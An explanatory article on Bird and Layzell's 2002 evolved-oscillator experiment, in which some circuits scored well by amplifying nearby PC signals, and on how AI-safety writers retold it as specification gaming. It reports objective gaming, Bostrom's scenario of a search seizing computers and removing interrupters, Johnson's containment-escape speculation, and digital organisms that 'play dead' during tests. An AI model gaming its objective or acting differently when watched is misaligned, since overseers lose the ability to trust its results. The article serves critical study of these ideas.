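# Bird and Layzell's evolved radio: the 2002 circuit experiment and its use as an example of specification gaming

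## The task, the circuit board and the scoring rule

The evolved radio is a set of transistor circuits produced by an automated search for an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own repeating electrical signal. In *The evolved radio and its implications*, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002) reported that some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably and instead seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers. Writers on AI safety now often cite the case as an example of specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

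Layzell ran the oscillator experiments and finished a doctorate on evolved circuits at the University of Sussex in 2001. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) puts the work about three years before the article, which is consistent with that date. Bird, also at Sussex, wrote up the experiments with him for an evolutionary computation conference in Honolulu in May 2002. Their paper is mostly about biology and robotics, particularly how a new sense organ can arise, but the oscillator work began as an engineering problem.

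### An oscillator without capacitors

Many electronic devices use oscillators, for example to supply a computer's clock signal or set a radio transmitter's frequency. A common way to build one is to feed part of an amplifier's output back into its input. The faint random noise present in any circuit travels around this loop, grows on each pass, and settles into a regular wave.

The timing usually comes from a resistor and a capacitor. The capacitor stores charge, and the resistor controls how quickly the charge drains away. The resistance in ohms multiplied by the capacitance in farads gives the RC time constant in seconds. A 10,000-ohm resistor with a 4-nanofarad capacitor gives 40 microseconds, the length of one cycle at Layzell's target frequency of 25 kHz (25,000 cycles per second). In a real oscillator, though, the period is the time constant multiplied by a factor that depends on the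 design.

Slower oscillations need a larger product of resistance and capacitance. Large capacitors are difficult to make on a chip, so manufacturers generally put them outside it, which adds cost. Layzell wanted an oscillator with a precise frequency and no capacitors. Every wire and transistor has a little unintended capacitance, which engineers call parasitic and normally try to design around, but a search could perhaps find a way to use it.

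### Evolving circuits in real hardware

The search used an evolutionary algorithm, which *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes as applied to electronics. Each candidate design is a string, usually of bits, that specifies details such as which components connect to each other. The first strings are random. A formula called the fitness function scores each candidate, and those with higher scores are more likely to survive or leave offspring, which are made by recombining and mutating the strings. The cycle repeats over many generations until a candidate scores well enough to count as a solution.

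Whoever runs the search has to write the fitness function but does not need to know how the winning circuit will work. Layzell saw this as one of the method's attractions, because a person with little or no knowledge of electronics could specify a behaviour and get a circuit that produces it.

Circuits can be scored in a simulator or on a laboratory bench. A simulator is convenient because the experimenter can see the voltage at any point in the circuit. But simulators model components in the arrangements that engineers normally use, and evolved circuits often use them in other ways. Simulators also tend to assume a single value for properties that vary between real components. Most simulations gave the BC109, a common transistor, a current gain of 350, while the ones on sale ranged from 200 to 800. A circuit that depends on a gain of 350 will probably fail when somebody builds it.

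In intrinsic hardware evolution, the computer builds and measures every candidate circuit in real hardware, so nobody has to model the physics. The search can also use small effects that no simulator includes, such as slight delays, the closeness of two components and fluctuations on the power line. The drawback is that any physical effect that raises the score can end up as part of the design, whether or not the experimenter knows it exists.

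There was good reason to think the approach could work for timing. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* described a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Thompson, another Sussex researcher, evolved it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells that a computer can rewire by writing to the chip's memory. The task would have been trivial with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the incoming wave, but Thompson allowed neither. The search could use only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip. It had to arrange cells that respond within a few nanoseconds so that together they distinguished waves with periods of 0.1 and 1 millisecond. Many people thought this would be impossible.

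Thompson's evolutionary run took two to three weeks. After roughly 4,100 generations of fifty candidates each, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 volts for the other. Only 32 cells contributed to this behaviour. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value.

Earlier attempts at scoring checked only whether the output voltage was above or below the chip's logic threshold. They failed because the search needs small improvements in a circuit to bring small gains in score. A useless circuit that only connected its input to its output could also score just well enough to trap the search, so Thompson tuned two constants in his scoring formula to give that circuit a score of zero.

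Thompson had also evolved an oscillator, but only in simulation. It used 100 logic gates, each reacting in about a nanosecond, to produce a 4 kHz signal. According to Layzell, it combined two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency to produce a slow beat, as two nearly identical musical notes do. A slow oscillator without capacitors was therefore a reasonable goal, and Layzell wanted to make one in real hardware from individual transistors.

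### The evolvable motherboard

In a gate array, the manufacturer fixes the cells and how they can connect, and researchers cannot probe inside the chip to see what an evolved circuit is doing. Layzell built the evolvable motherboard to avoid both problems.

The board is a triangular matrix of analogue switches, about 1,500 in the 1998 description. It holds up to six plug-in boards, which carry whatever components the experimenter wants to try. The matrix is triangular because joining wire A to wire B is the same as joining B to A, so half of a square grid allows every combination of connections. Layzell put the number of possible circuits at about 10⁴²⁰. Most of them are useless because so many switches are closed that every wire connects to every other.

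An analogue switch passes a voltage of any size, whereas a digital switch would pass only "high" or "low". When closed, each of Layzell's switches behaves like a resistor of around 50 ohms, with a little capacitance and inductance. Bird and Layzell therefore warn that the switches may play an active part in any circuit that evolves on the board, as well as connecting its components.

Layzell plugged in ten bipolar transistors for the oscillator. These are standard amplifying components with three terminals. An interface card in an ordinary PC set the switches and could turn a string of bits into a working circuit in less than a millisecond.

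The search was conventional. It was generational, so each round replaced the population with a new one. Single-point crossover made new strings by cutting two parent strings at the same place and joining the front of one to the back of the other. Selection was rank-based, so a candidate's chance of becoming a parent depended on its place in the order, not on how far ahead its score was. In Thompson's version, the top candidate had, on average, twice as many offspring as the one in the middle. The search also used elitism, copying the best candidate unchanged into the next generation so that an unlucky mutation could not destroy a good design.

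### The fitness function

The PC took a reading every 100 microseconds, and a 25 kHz wave goes through two and a half cycles in that time. Readings of the raw wave would have missed most of it, and one frequency could have been mistaken for another, an error called aliasing. Earlier evolved oscillators, described in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), had met their fitness goal by aliasing a harmonic (a whole-number multiple) of the target frequency.

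Layzell's set-up avoided the problem with a frequency-to-voltage converter between the board and the PC. Given a signal of more than 10 millivolts, the converter puts out a steady voltage in proportion to the signal's frequency, on a scale from 0 to 6 volts. The target of 25 kHz sat in the middle, at 3 volts. After setting the switches, the system waited 5 milliseconds for the instruments to settle and then took 20 samples, one every 100 microseconds. From these it worked out the score:

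```
fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)    if f > 60 Hz
fitness = a                                                        if f ≤ 60 Hz
```

Here *a* is the amplitude (size) of the output signal and *f* is its frequency, both averaged over the 20 samples. The terms f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings, and f_target is the target frequency, 25,000 Hz.

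The last bracket rewards closeness to the target. The part between the upright bars is the signal's distance from 25 kHz in either direction, and the formula subtracts that distance from 25,000. The result rises from zero at 0 Hz to 25,000 at the target, then falls back to zero at 50 kHz, which is also the top of the converter's range. Without the bars, the bracket would reduce to *f*, and the score would keep rising with frequency past the target.

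The ratio f_min / f_max rewards steadiness. It equals 1 if all 20 readings agree and shrinks as they spread out.

The constant *k* sets how much frequency counts relative to amplitude. Bird and Layzell use the same letter for the converter's constant. If the two are the same, *k* is 3 volts divided by 25,000 Hz, and a perfect frequency term comes to 3 volts. The amplitude of a 50-millivolt signal would then add only 0.05 to the score, so a weak signal could still score well if its frequency looked right.

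A few hypothetical signals show how the frequency term works. A perfectly steady signal at 25 kHz scores 25,000*k*. One that averages 20 kHz, with a lowest reading 0.8 times its highest, scores 0.8 × 20,000*k*, or 16,000*k*. One that averages 25 kHz, but with a lowest reading half its highest, scores 12,500*k*, the same as a perfectly steady signal at half the target frequency. Signals that fall short on frequency or steadiness still get partial credit, which a search of this kind needs.

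The scoring rule checked whether a signal was steady over only 2 milliseconds, using twenty samples taken 100 microseconds apart. A 25 kHz signal completes only 50 cycles in that time. Thompson's test of each circuit lasted five seconds. A shorter test lets the computer evaluate far more candidates, but Layzell's scoring would not have penalised a signal that stayed steady for 2 milliseconds and drifted immediately afterwards.

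The 60 Hz floor excludes mains hum. British mains electricity alternates at 50 Hz, and sensitive circuits pick it up easily. Without the floor, a circuit could have scored a few points for "oscillating" just by picking up the hum. So Layzell foresaw that a signal from the surroundings might get into the measurement, and blocked the obvious one. The floor does not exclude outside signals at higher frequencies.

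### Why noise earned points

The formula includes *a* in both lines, so a circuit got credit for any output, even one that was not an oscillation.

In some preliminary experiments, Layzell had used a fitness function that rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, and the search did not get started. A loop of logic gates or operational amplifiers (ready-made amplifiers with very high gain) is likely to oscillate without much help. But a network of single transistors will oscillate only if the steady voltages and currents at each transistor are right, and random switch settings are extremely unlikely to get them right. If no circuit in the first generation oscillates, they all score the same, and selection has no basis for choosing between them.

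To fix this, Bird and Layzell rewarded output amplitude, "even if the signal was just noise". This was a sensible first step because a circuit that turns faint noise into larger noise has at least one transistor working as an amplifier, and an amplifier with the right feedback is an oscillator. Machine-learning researchers use the same technique, called reward shaping, when they give an agent some reward on the way to solving a task instead of only at the end. Krakovna and colleagues caution that these extra rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless they take a particular mathematical form.

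Layzell's formula had no way to remove the amplitude reward once real oscillators began to appear. It also did not test whether a circuit was generating its signal or only amplifying one from elsewhere. A circuit scored on both terms if the amplified signal was above 10 millivolts and 60 Hz and stayed reasonably steady for 2 milliseconds.

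## What the circuits did and what the authors concluded

### Ten working oscillators

Ten of Layzell's 20 runs succeeded, each producing a circuit that oscillated within 1% of the 25 kHz target with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators from intrinsic hardware evolution to reach their target frequency.

It is still unclear how the evolved oscillators kept time. Bird and Layzell probed a typical one with an oscilloscope, which plots voltage against time, and ruled out the slow beat between two fast oscillations that Thompson's simulated oscillator had used. They also simulated the circuits with all the parasitic capacitance they expected in the real ones, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate. They thought the board's switches "almost certainly" mattered. Although the board was built for inspection, they could probe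 only the switches' outer connections, not the circuitry inside the chips.

The circuits also depended on individual components. When the experimenters replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by up to 30%. At 25 kHz, that is a shift of 7.5 kHz, thirty times the 1% margin, so the design would be of little use to a manufacturer. Harding, Miller and Rietman describe a milder case in *Evolution in Materio*, an oscillator that Huelsbergen and colleagues evolved on a gate array. Its frequency changes slightly on a different chip of the same kind. It also produced a sawtooth wave instead of the square wave normal for a digital chip, because the fitness function did nothing to keep the transistors fully on or fully off.

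### High scores without stable oscillation

Some other circuits scored well, but the oscilloscope showed signals of only about 10 to 50 millivolts, with rapidly fluctuating frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying signals from PCs in the laboratory.

According to Bird and Layzell, the copper tracks printed on the evolvable motherboard acted as an aerial. The tracks were meant to carry signals between components, but any length of metal picks up a small voltage from the electromagnetic fields around it. An aerial this small can supply hardly any current, so the voltage collapses unless whatever it feeds has a very high input impedance, meaning that it draws almost no current.

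The tracks led to a programmable switch that the evolved design left open. This provided the impedance, since an open switch on this board has at least 100 million ohms. The transistors then amplified the faint signal enough for the frequency-to-voltage converter to register it. The signal wandered when somebody watched it on the oscilloscope, but it was steady enough over the 2 milliseconds of sampling to score well. Its weakness probably lowered the score very little, since amplitude seems to have counted for far less than frequency.

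### The evidence for a radio

The high impedance is the best-supported part of this account. In many of the non-oscillating circuits, the steady output voltage rose when a person's hand came close. It stayed high while the person remained there and fell if the person was earthed (in electrical contact with the ground). An electrometer, which measures electric charge while drawing almost no current, behaves the same way. A circuit with ordinary input impedance would drain away such a small charge before it could have a lasting effect.

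However, the hand test shows that the circuits were sensitive to static charge, not that they received a radio signal. Bird and Layzell also saw the effect in "many of the non-oscillating circuits", but do not say whether all of those were among the circuits they call radios.

Bird and Layzell are more cautious about the radio signals, and introduce their explanation with "It seems". They do not say what frequency the emission had, which part of a PC produced it, or how many circuits were involved. They refer to "some circuits", while Salon, which interviewed both men, describes one. They also report no test in which they switched off the nearby PCs or put the board in an earthed metal box to see whether the signal disappeared.

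Without such a test, it is hard to rule out that interference from a PC reached the circuits along a power lead or an interface cable rather than through the air. Some of Layzell's oscillators did react to tiny disturbances in their power supply. Radio pickup is still plausible, since PCs give off signals and these circuits had very sensitive inputs. Bird and Layzell's inference is reasonable, but they did not demonstrate that the signal arrived by radio.

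Calling the circuits a "radio" also overstates what they did. An ordinary radio receiver has a tuner to select one frequency and a detector to recover the sound or data the wave carries. Bird and Layzell describe only an aerial and an amplifier. If the circuits simply amplified what they picked up, the original signal must have been at tens of kilohertz for them to score well. A 25 kHz radio wave is 12 kilometres long, and a PC in the same room is a tiny fraction of that distance away. At that range, the pickup is more like mains hum getting into a hi-fi than a radio receiving a distant station, so Salon's "radiated hum" is fairly accurate. Bird and Layzell put "radio" in inverted commas in their abstract, though they later write of a "novel radio wave sensor".

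### An oscilloscope, a soldering iron and the order of the switches

Layzell had already seen a circuit make use of laboratory equipment. In an experiment he reported in 1998, the target was a NOT gate, a circuit whose output is high when its input is low and vice versa. After about 2,000 generations the search found one that worked almost perfectly, although it had no connection to the board's 0-volt line and so no apparent return path for the current. The current was returning through the 10-million-ohm input of the oscilloscope Layzell was using to watch the circuit. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the circuit stopped working.

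Bird and Layzell add that the circuit also worked in SPICE, a standard circuit simulator, with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope. Unlike the later oscillators, this gate did not depend on particular transistors. Layzell plugged in other transistor boards and got almost identical scores.

Some of the evolved oscillators stopped working when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains, despite good laboratory power supplies and extensive filtering. The circuits did not need the iron, however, because they worked with it on or off once the computer had set the switches again.

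The circuit oscillated only if the computer set the switches in the original order, even though a different order produced the same final connections. Bird and Layzell suggest that it depended on some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that only one sequence produced. Disconnecting the soldering iron presumably disturbed the power supply enough to take the circuit out of its working state.

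Other laboratories had similar trouble. Jason Lohn, who led research on evolvable systems at NASA's Ames Research Center, told Salon about circuits that had evolved with a faulty power wire. Repairing the wire often stopped many of the most promising circuits from working.

Bird and Layzell compare their circuits to organisms in very stable environments, which can specialise closely, whereas a varied environment favours more general solutions. An experimenter could restrict the search to get circuits that are easier to understand, but would lose any benefit from unconventional designs. The authors were most interested in one such benefit, the possibility of a new kind of sensor.

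### Novel sensors and Pask's ear

Bird and Layzell wanted to know how evolution can produce a novel sensor, one that responds to something in the environment that the organism did not use before. Their 2002 paper does not discuss AI risk.

Their main biological example is the mammalian ear. In fish, the hyomandibular bone was once part of the gill apparatus and later propped up the jaw. In four-limbed animals it became a support that also transmitted vibrations, and it gradually grew finer and better at transmitting them. It is now the stapes, one of the three small bones in the human middle ear. The other two came from bones of the old jaw joint.

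The biologist François Jacob called this kind of process tinkering. A tinkerer often has no plan and adapts whatever is available, while an engineer starts with a clear goal and tries to stop one part of a system from interfering with another. On the evolvable motherboard, tracks meant as wiring had become an aerial, and a switch had become useful because it was open. Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a sensor in a similar way, an electrochemical "ear" made by the British cybernetician Gordon Pask.

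Pask described the device in 1958. He put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed an electric current through the solution. Threads of iron formed where the current was strongest. They conducted better than the solution, so more current flowed through them, while threads that carried no current tended to dissolve. Because the total current was limited, the threads competed for it.

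Pask rewarded the system by increasing the current, which let the threads grow further, but did not specify their shape. Their growth was sensitive to vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution, so any of these could become a useful input if it affected the reward. In about half a day he trained one dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. He also grew systems that responded to magnetism and to differences in acidity.

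The evidence for the ear is thin. In *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, Bird and Di Paolo (2008) draw on the memories of Stafford Beer. He worked with Pask on the first version one night in 1956 or 1957. They hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street in London to pick up the dawn traffic, and Pask announced that the cell was "growing an ear". More than forty years later, Beer could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the cell. Bird and Di Paolo know of no independent replication.

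In his account, Beer does not explain how the microphone's signal reached the cell. If it went in as an electric current, the microphone was the sensor, and the threads only came to respond to a signal it had already converted.

Pask rewarded his system for responding to sound, whereas Layzell rewarded circuits for producing a steady 25 kHz output, and any sensitivity to the surroundings was a side effect. Bird and Layzell do not dwell on this difference. An animal's ear is useful because the animal can act on what it hears, but the radio circuits did nothing with the signal except pass it on. They had become sensitive to their environment in a new way, which is only part of what people usually mean by a sense.

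Bird and Layzell nevertheless call both devices "epistemically autonomous", theorist Peter Cariani's term for systems that are not limited to the information channels their designers chose. In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), Bird, Layzell and colleagues recommend both devices to artists as models for interactive works that might behave in new ways.

In the 2002 paper, Bird and Layzell list three properties that a device needs for selection to turn it into a novel sensor. It must exist in the physical world, its basic parts must have no fixed functions, and those parts must be sensitive to a wide range of stimuli. Pask's chemical solution fits easily because it began as raw material with no structure. A transistor has a normal function, but Layzell's search could use it outside its conventional operating range. Requiring a physical device rules out simulation from the start,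 so the authors have to defend that requirement separately.

### Could a simulation produce a novel sensor?

Bird and Layzell begin their defence by arguing that a programmer who simulates a creature with sensors must write down how each stimulus changes the state of each sensor. The programmer can include only the parts of the world that seem relevant, because including everything would take too much computing power. These choices fix the possible interactions between sensor and environment before the search begins.

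Bird and Layzell argue that choosing a stimulus from somebody else's finite list is not the same as constructing a sensor, even if the stimulus is new to the simulated creature because its ancestors never used it. They draw on the biologist Richard Lewontin, who argued that the world can be divided into niches in infinitely many ways and that only the presence of an organism shows which divisions are real niches. Similarly, they argue, nobody can list all the possible stimuli in advance.

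This is convincing as a practical point. Somebody simulating an oscillator would have no reason to include the PCs across the room. SPICE could reproduce the oscilloscope case, but only after somebody added a resistor to represent the oscilloscope. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) likewise attributes the evolved radio to the use of a physical medium instead of a simplified simulation. That is fair for this trick, but other tricks have evolved in simulated circuits, such as the oscillators' use of aliasing to meet their goal.

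Physical experiments have their own drawbacks. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, discusses a study of swimming robots with evolved tails. Using real water gave the researchers all the complicated fluid dynamics without any modelling, whereas a simulation would have lost some of that detail. But they had to make the tails by hand, and the study had only three robots and ten generations. Layzell's experiments were feasible largely because his board needed no such handwork between candidates.

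The argument is weaker as a claim about what is possible in principle, because a programmer can write the laws of a simulated world without foreseeing everything those laws allow. Bird and Layzell write "practically impossible" in their abstract, but in their introduction they say that only physical systems can "ever" construct novel sensors in a way analogous to nature.

In *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems* (2003), Tim Taylor, who studies artificial life, proposed building such a world using a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. Each genome would constrain what happens in the grid, and the organism's body would be whatever activity resulted. Because the organism would have no fixed boundary with its environment, the programmer would not have to decide in advance what its sensors were.

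Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, describes a more general approach, in which simulated components have several physical properties. A part might first evolve because it moves a limb, but also happen to be sensitive to light. If that sensitivity later proved useful, selection could turn the part into a simple eye. The virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s could not have evolved a new sensor this way, because only their limbs obeyed simulated physics, while their sensors and controllers were predefined components outside it.

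Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, argues that the extra possibilities were always present in physics, and that a novelty of this kind exposes a gap in the observer's model. On that view, a rich enough simulation could surprise its own programmer. Bird and Layzell could object that Taylor's programmer still has to write in the sensitivity to light, whereas nobody at Sussex had to add copper's response to electromagnetic fields or even think of it. But that response also existed before Layzell's search began. Taylor accepts that the most impressive examples so far come from physical systems, and cites the evolved radio as one. Most simulated worlds are still too simple, and their components have too few properties.

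Most later physical work has gone in other directions. Harding and colleagues connected a variant of the evolvable motherboard to an ordinary liquid crystal display. An evolutionary algorithm chose where to apply voltages and where to read the result, and found settings that made the liquid crystal distinguish between tones. Nobody had designed the material for this task, but the experimenters still supplied the input, so it was not a novel sensor in Bird and Layzell's sense.

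Braccini (2024) found in *Metasensor* that researchers had made little progress on evolving physical sensors since Pask and Thompson, mainly because robots cannot easily alter their own hardware. Braccini proposes giving a robot a wide variety of general-purpose sensors and software that keeps changing how it interprets their signals. One candidate sensor detects electric fields at frequencies from 10 MHz to 26.5 GHz. A designer would still choose the sensors, but with a range that wide, the robot might find a use for signals the designer had never considered.

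## How the story reached AI-safety writing and how it changed

### "Cheating" in the press

Bird and Layzell wrote that evolution had taken advantage of a scoring rule that rewarded amplifiers, but they did not call their circuits cheats. The word "cheated" came from Duncan Graham-Rowe's article *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, published in *New Scientist* on 31 August 2002, about three months after the Honolulu conference. Graham-Rowe wrote that a circuit had "stunned engineers by turning itself into a radio receiver" and that it had in essence cheated, because it relayed oscillations from a nearby computer instead of generating its own.

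Layzell told Graham-Rowe that several thousand generations of evolution produce a clear winner. According to the article, neither researcher could explain why this winner was a radio. Bird thought "one sudden key mutation" had probably let the circuit pick up radio frequencies.

Graham-Rowe wrote that the circuits that oscillated best survived, but left out that circuits also earned points for amplitude. Those points help explain the result because they could have led the search to an amplifier first. A single mutation could then have connected a copper track to the amplifier's input and given it a signal to amplify, so Bird's guess is plausible.

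Graham-Rowe also mentions "exhaustive testing" that identified a long track on the board as the antenna. Bird and Layzell may have done more tests than they published, but their paper describes none that traced the signal to a particular track.

The story spread online within days. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) appeared on 2 September, and four days later Jason Cunliffe forwarded the opening of the *New Scientist* article to a mailing list on Python in education. A reader also sent the story to the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit interested in nanotechnology and other future technologies. The resulting item, *Automated engineering reinvents radio*, quoted the reader as writing that the program had produced a radio instead of designing an oscillator "as it was told to do". Nobody had told the program to design an oscillator.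 Layzell had given it a formula, and the radio circuits scored well on it. Many later versions have the same outline as the reader's, in which a machine gets an instruction and does something else.

Two years later, Salon also reported that the circuit "cheated", but mentioned that a few other circuits had worked as intended. Layzell described his reaction as "a mixture of respect and humor", like the reaction to watching a child solve a common problem in an original way.

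Bird called the radio an "intuition pump", a phrase the philosopher Daniel Dennett coined for a thought experiment that makes a conclusion feel right without proving it. Dennett first used it to criticise another philosopher's argument, and later advised readers to vary the details of such thought experiments to find out which details produce the intuition. The evolved radio was a real experiment, but writers on AI have used it in much the same way, and several have changed its details, apparently by accident.

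### Bostrom's argument about tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the story in *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book on the risks of AI that greatly exceeds human ability. It appears in Chapter 10, in a box titled "Strange solutions from blind search", alongside Thompson's tone-discriminating circuit.

The box supports Bostrom's reply to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested building advanced AI as a tool instead of an agent. *Superintelligence 16*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, quotes Karnofsky's main example, Google Maps. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the user can reject. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out.

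Bostrom replies that a very capable tool would probably have to search for solutions its programmers could not work out themselves. The programmers would write a formal test of success and leave the software to find something that passed. A powerful enough search might find a disastrous solution that passed the test. A tool that only recommended plans would not remove this danger, because a person might carry out a bad plan without noticing what was wrong with it.

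Bostrom also worries about how a sophisticated search might plan where to look and what resources to use. One such plan could begin with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone likely to interrupt, and the tool would then be acting like an agent.

The evolved radio is good evidence that a search can pass a formal test in a way nobody intended. It does not support the worry about planning, because Layzell's algorithm only repeated a fixed cycle of scoring, selection and breeding. Bostrom says that the searches of the time were too weak to find a plan for taking over the world, and he does not claim that they were dangerous.

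Much of the disagreement with Karnofsky is about whether people would catch a bad solution before using it. Bostrom accepts in an endnote that they might, depending partly on how easy the solution is to understand. The Sussex experiment offers some support for each side. Bird and Layzell needed only an oscilloscope to see that the radio circuits were not oscillating properly, which is the kind of check Karnofsky had in mind. But they never worked out how their successful oscillators kept time, so they could test what a circuit did on the bench but did not know what might make it fail elsewhere.

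Another objection in the reading-group guide is that a powerful tool need not search for plans at all. It might only predict the consequences of a plan a person had already made. Such a tool would select its answers for accuracy, not for their effect on the world. The radio has little bearing on this possibility, since Layzell's algorithm searched for designs.

### Johnson's warning

The science writer Steven Johnson thought Bostrom's passing reference deserved more attention and built an essay around it, *Superintelligence Now!*, published in How We Get To Next. The essay opens by suggesting that if AI ever enslaves humanity, the last historians will look back on Bird and Layzell's experiment as an omen.

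Johnson expected that people would need some kind of evolutionary algorithm to build a superintelligence. They might then be unable to understand how it worked or what it was using to reach its goals, just as Bird and Layzell were puzzled by their circuit. It would find resources its designers had not thought of, and their attempts to contain it would fail. Johnson suggested that a superintelligence might hijack the NASDAQ stock exchange or the internet, as the circuit had "hijacked" signals from nearby computers.

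The prediction about evolutionary algorithms has not held up so far. Developers train today's leading models on vast amounts of internet data and then with reinforcement learning, as *AI Finds A Way* describes. But Johnson's concern about understanding does not depend on the training method, since these models are also very hard to interpret.

The experiment gives less support to the warning about containment. Johnson writes that the search escaped "the boundaries of the simulation", but Layzell measured every circuit in real hardware, without a simulation. The 2002 paper also mentions no shielding around the board that the circuits would have had to get past. "Hijacked" is misleading too, because picking up a stray signal does nothing to the computer that emits it.

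Johnson also warns that an AI asked for an oscillator might turn the whole planet into a circuit for generating sine waves because people had not stated the objective clearly enough. The scale is imaginary, but this fits the experiment better than Johnson's other warning because Layzell's formula did reward something other than what he wanted.

### Krakovna's list

By 2018, several people had collected examples of AI systems meeting their objectives in unintended ways. On 2 April that year, Krakovna (2018) combined these examples into a master list in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She thanked Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, among others, and invited readers to submit more cases through an online form.

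Krakovna wrote in the original post that she wanted behaviours that were "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". She also checked that each submission fitted the definition of specification gaming and was not merely surprising. The list had 30 examples when she published it and around 60 by April 2020, when DeepMind published an article on the subject.

The list is a spreadsheet with a short description and a source for each case. In a saved copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, the evolved radio is titled "Oscillator" and described in one sentence: a genetic algorithm (a common type of evolutionary algorithm) is supposed to configure a circuit as an oscillator, "but instead makes a radio to pick up signals from neighboring computers". The column for crediting the example's contributor is blank.

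The radio fits Krakovna's criterion for the list more clearly than Thompson's circuit, which also came from Sussex. The radio circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Thompson's circuit is listed under "Logic gate" because it relied on a gate with no connection to the rest, but despite this strange design it did tell the two tones apart, as Thompson wanted.

The spreadsheet links to a copy of the 2002 paper on a Duke University website. Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) mistakenly credited the experiment to "a team from Duke University", possibly because of a copy like this. Bird was at Sussex, and by the time the paper came out Layzell was at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol.

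Krakovna later wrote that the list had caught on far more than she expected, given that she had spent only about ten hours on it. She thought it helped that the examples were fun to read and that other people could contribute. She said she collected so many because people who hear one example tend to answer that the designer could have closed that loophole. It is harder to believe that designers would have foreseen all 50, though each may look obvious afterwards.

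This argument is reasonable and does not depend much on any one entry. If the description of the radio were badly wrong, dozens of other examples would remain. But people also use the entries one at a time. One reader told Krakovna that they had often made up examples in conversation before the list existed, and that it helped to have cases they knew had really happened. Someone using the radio this way needs the details to be right, and the list's one-sentence description leaves most of them out.

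### A fuller version in 2026

In August 2026, Krakovna and five co-authors published *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. They meant it as a sequel to a similar collection about evolutionary algorithms, and one of their aims was to verify the stories' historical accuracy. For 16 of the stories, the scientists involved gave new first-hand accounts. The rest came from published papers, interviews and other public sources, and Krakovna and her co-authors sometimes contacted the researchers for more detail. The section on the evolved radio quotes the 2002 paper but no new testimony.

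It explains why the radio scored well much better than the earlier retellings do. It describes the points for noise, the target frequency and the reward for steadiness, and mentions that each test sampled only 2 milliseconds of the signal. It also quotes Bird and Layzell's cautious explanation, although its own text presents the radio as a definite discovery.

Some later accounts are less accurate about the purpose of the experiment. In these accounts, Bird and Layzell set the task to test whether evolution could repurpose hardware, and removed the capacitors to force an unusual solution. The paper gives a more practical reason for removing them, which is that large capacitors are hard to put on a chip. Bird and Layzell used the results to discuss evolutionary tinkering, but that does not mean they designed the oscillator task to test it. The difference matters a little because a radio is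 less surprising in an experiment designed to find strange uses for components.

### Which changes matter

Several other details changed as the story passed from writer to writer. The most important differences from the 2002 paper are these:

| Retelling | Its version | Bird and Layzell's report |
|---|---|---|
| Graham-Rowe | Evolution produced a clear winner, which was a radio | Ten of 20 runs produced working oscillators, and some other circuits seem to have amplified outside signals |
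| Bostrom | Some circuits "sensed" whether an oscilloscope was monitoring the board | A circuit stopped working without the oscilloscope, which gave it a path to 0 volts |
| Johnson | The output was a reliable sine wave, almost indistinguishable from that of an engineered oscillator | The signal was 10 to 50 millivolts, with rapidly fluctuating frequency |
| *AI Finds A Way* | A circuit earned a near-perfect score | Some circuits "achieved high fitness" |

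According to the paper, the circuit's output was bad and the scoring rule did not detect this. If Johnson's description were right, the circuit would have supplied a usable 25 kHz wave for as long as the nearby PCs stayed on. An engineer might object to the signal's source, but the output would have been what Layzell asked for. Bostrom makes a similar mistake in writing that the circuit produced "the desired oscillating output". The bad output makes the radio a clearer case of a faulty objective than it would be in Johnson's version, but also a less frightening one, because an ordinary laboratory instrument exposed the problem.

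Leaving out the successful runs makes the search look more prone to cheating than it was. Half of the runs produced real oscillators, even though the same flawed formula scored them all. The experiment shows that a search can exploit such a flaw, but without a count of the radio circuits it gives no good estimate of how often that happens. Salon mentioned the successes in 2004, but Bostrom, Johnson and *AI Finds A Way* all left them out.

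Bostrom's remark about the oscilloscope is probably the most misleading change, because it suggests a system that can tell when people are monitoring it and so might behave well only while they watch. Krakovna's list has a real example of this. A researcher tested digital organisms in an isolated environment and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and "play dead" during it, then went on replicating outside. Layzell's circuit had no second behaviour to switch to, and it needed the oscilloscope, like its transistors, in order to work.

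Bostrom also writes that the researchers first concluded that the radio "should not work". The 2002 paper contains no such remark about the radio. The remark would fit the circuit that used the oscilloscope and had no obvious return path for its current, so Bostrom may have merged the two cases. *AI Finds A Way* likewise says that the radio circuit looked as if it should not work.

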